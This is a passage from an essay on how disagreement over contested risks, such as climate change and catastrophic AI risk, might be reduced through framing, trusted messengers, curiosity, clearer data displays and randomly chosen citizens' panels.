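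### What people know and whose side they are on

Besides discussion, one possible remedy is Kahan's main advice, which is to stop asking questions that make people declare an allegiance. Good biology teachers already avoid such questions when they teach evolution, and Kahan thinks public officials can do something similar, giving south-east Florida as his example.

In a 2013 survey of about 1,500 residents of Miami-Dade, Broward, Palm Beach and Monroe counties, the left and right were as divided over climate change as in the rest of the country, and the most science-literate residents were the most divided. Yet the four counties had adopted a joint climate plan with 110 measures to carry out over five years, including barriers to protect hospitals and power stations from rising seas, stricter building codes, more public transport and energy-efficiency standards. Republican and Democratic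 officials supported the plan, and large majorities of residents, whatever they thought was causing global warming, wanted local government to prepare for higher seas.

Kahan's explanation is that people in the national debate are asked whose side they are on, while the counties asked residents what they knew about living in a place that floods. They did this at dozens of open meetings, many run by businesses and residents' groups. At one meeting, a moderator who had recently moved from Chicago asked what Republicans in Washington had against science. Broward's Democratic mayor, Kristin Jacobs, pointed out that local businesses were sponsoring the event and that three of the four county mayors taking part were Republicans.

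The case is encouraging but hard to generalize from. Kahan belonged to a research team that advised the counties, and he did not compare them with similar places where the same approach had failed. Florida's residents also had an unusually visible problem. A person who doubts that humans are warming the planet can still want a sea wall, so residents could agree on much of the plan without agreeing about the science.

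That may be the most useful lesson for AI. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could still agree that a hospital needs a way to keep working if its AI system fails, or that an independent body should be able to inspect the most powerful models. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both parties in competitive states and districts favour a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. But people can't see catastrophic risk the way they can see a flooded street, and how much to spend on preventing it depends on how likely they think it is.

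The same approach could help specialists. An organizer could ask each of them to state the best case for a high estimate and for a low one before giving their own, so that describing an argument would not count as taking a side. But the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could already summarize each other's arguments well, and their estimates hardly changed. Separating knowledge from allegiance clarifies a disagreement, but does not remove it when people understand the same arguments and weigh them differently.

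### Unexpected messengers and curious readers

Jacobs's answer relied on a second remedy, showing people that members of their own group take a risk seriously. The best evidence for it is the HPV vaccine experiment, in which opinions were less divided when experts argued against the position their apparent values suggested. There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2021 Matthew Goldberg and colleagues reported on a month of online advertisements about climate change, designed to appeal to Republicans, in two closely contested congressional districts. Republicans there became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is real, caused by humans and harmful.

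An effect of that size is useful, but it is small compared with the gap between the parties. The approach also works only while people still regard the messenger as one of their own. A conservative who repeatedly warns about climate change may start to look like a liberal, and former colleagues may soon see a safety researcher who joins an AI company as its spokesman.

Kahan and colleagues suggested in 2017 that science curiosity, the desire to learn about science for its own sake, might protect people from identity-protective reasoning. They measured it partly by what people chose to read. People who know more science are more divided over climate change, but as curiosity rose, concern about climate change rose on both the left and the right, and the gap between them did not widen.

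In an experiment, participants chose between a news story that supported concern about the climate and one that supported scepticism. The headlines presented one story as surprising and the other as unsurprising. Less curious people mostly chose the story that suited their politics, while highly curious people tended to prefer the surprising one, even when it went against their politics.

Readers who choose an unwelcome story may still dismiss it. Curious liberals and conservatives also remained far apart on climate change, although curiosity did not widen the gap. In later surveys by Pennycook and colleagues, cognitive sophistication, which includes openness to contrary evidence, did not bring Republicans closer to the scientific view of global warming. This is only indirect evidence against curiosity. The larger practical difficulty is that the 2017 study compared people who already differed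 in curiosity. It did not show that anyone can make a voter or an expert more curious, though an organizer could select curious people.

### Help with reading the evidence

Some bias in experiments like Kahan's may arise because the figures are hard to read, so people guess from what they already think. If so, clearer presentation should reduce it. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 2,000 British residents. Some read a table on whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. The researchers compared people who scored high and low on right-wing authoritarianism, a measure of support for traditional morality, obedience and harsh punishment.

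Everyone who saw this table saw it twice. In the first experiment, the second showing included a written explanation of the arithmetic. Accuracy improved, but the bias fell only slightly, and that drop could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, the researchers printed percentages in the table.

| Share reading the table correctly | Congenial result | Uncongenial result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
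| Low authoritarianism, counts only | 66% | 47% | 19 |
| Low authoritarianism, with percentages | 87% | 74% | 13 |
| High authoritarianism, counts only | 64% | 31% | 33 |
| High authoritarianism, with percentages | 64% | 62% | 2 |

Percentages nearly eliminated the bias among people high in authoritarianism and reduced it somewhat among the others. These results come from only 171 people, because the analysis left out everyone with middling scores. No group saw the same table twice without help, so practice may have contributed. Practice is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because people in the first experiment had the same practice and remained biased. They were also given the right percentages, but had to read a paragraph to find them.

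An American study had less success. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, gave 1,000 adults figures on gun control or a skin cream. Some saw a table, and others saw the same figures as shaded parts of two equal lines, so that they could compare proportions by eye. The lines raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, which was still only a little better than guessing. They helped just as much with the skin cream as with gun control, so there was no sign of a special effect on political bias.

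Yu and Opfer also did not find that numeracy increased bias toward people's political views. Numeracy did seem to increase bias toward their prior beliefs, even about the skin cream, where no political identity was at stake. But Yu and Opfer had not planned that analysis, and most participants expected a skin cream to make rashes worse, which suggests that some were not paying attention.

Clearer figures should help specialists as well as voters. The World Bank staff who misread the table on the minimum wage might have done better if it had shown percentages. But forecasts of catastrophic AI risk, unlike that table, have no right answer to read off. Gustafsson and colleagues describe a closer parallel. In an experiment by Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues, people saw a forecast that a law on carrying guns would prevent between 500 and 9,000 sexual assaults. People who favoured guns tended to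 think the higher numbers more likely, while those who didn't tended to think the lower ones more likely. A graph showing that the middle of the range was most likely greatly reduced this bias.

AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk mostly run from 0% to 70%, which makes it even easier for people to pick the end they prefer. Nobody can draw the equivalent graph, because specialists do not agree on which part of the range is most likely. An organizer could show how many specialists gave each answer, but readers might assume that the most common answer is the most probable.

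### What a citizens' panel could judge about AI

Suppose a government chose 200 people at random, gave them several weekends with specialists who disagree, and asked them about catastrophic AI risk. This panel could apply most of Anderson's tests by asking specialists who pays them, checking whether they answer objections, and noticing when they claim expertise outside their field. Jurors already do much of this. The panel could also judge whether a company had kept its promises about safety testing.

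Anderson's most powerful test is whether specialists agree. A citizen can rely on it for climate change, where nearly all the relevant scientists agree, but it would not help a panel judge the size of the risk from AI, because specialists disagree about it. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project argued for two months without settling the question, so a panel is unlikely to work out which side is right in a few weekends. If its members did converge on a number, they might only be following the speaker who had impressed them most.

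The panel could more usefully decide how large a risk would justify a particular precaution. Suppose it would require independent safety tests before a company releases its most powerful models if the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were above 0.05%. The project's sceptics finished with a median estimate of 0.12%, and the concerned participants with 20%. Both are above the threshold, so the panel could recommend the tests without deciding who is right. The disagreement would matter if the panel would accept a long halt in AI development only for a risk above 5%, because only the concerned group's estimate is that high.

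Questions like these are partly about values, on which specialists have no special authority. Landemore's argument is also stronger for these questions than for the probability that a future AI system will resist control. A nurse, a soldier and a software developer may each notice a drawback or a way of failing that the others would miss, but none of them has evidence about that probability.

The thresholds would still need care. Most people have little practice thinking about a chance of 1 in 2,000, and a panel might set a different threshold if it heard the same risk described as 5 in 10,000. Organizers could word the question in several ways and check whether the answers agree.

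### Would the verdict become coded too?

A panel may reach its conclusions fairly and still fail to convince the rest of the public, who will not have heard the evidence. They will learn of the verdict from the news, along with politicians' reactions to it, much as many parents learned of the HPV vaccine. If the panel recommended slowing AI development, it would contradict President Trump, and his supporters would have a reason to ask who had chosen its members and speakers. The parties already seem to be moving apart on AI. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Trump's opponents would be suspicious of a verdict in favour of rapid development, especially if an AI company had paid for the panel.

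Experience in Oregon suggests that this objection, though serious, is not always decisive. Panels of about two dozen randomly chosen citizens there have studied state ballot measures and written one-page statements for other voters. Kristinn Már and John Gastil tested whether voters would accept facts from these statements that were awkward for their own side. They found that the statements made voters better informed despite their partisan loyalties. This may not hold for a verdict on AI, which would arrive in the middle of a national argument, whereas a ballot measure may be new to most voters.

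Organizers could reduce the danger by having both parties approve the selection method and the list of speakers before anyone knew the result. They could also publish how Democrats and Republicans on the panel voted, and ask members from each party to present the recommendations together. If only one party's members supported a recommendation, publishing the votes would associate it more closely with that party, so the organizers would have to commit to publishing them in advance. If members of both parties supported it, a politician who rejected it would have to explain why members of his own party had supported it after hearing both sides.
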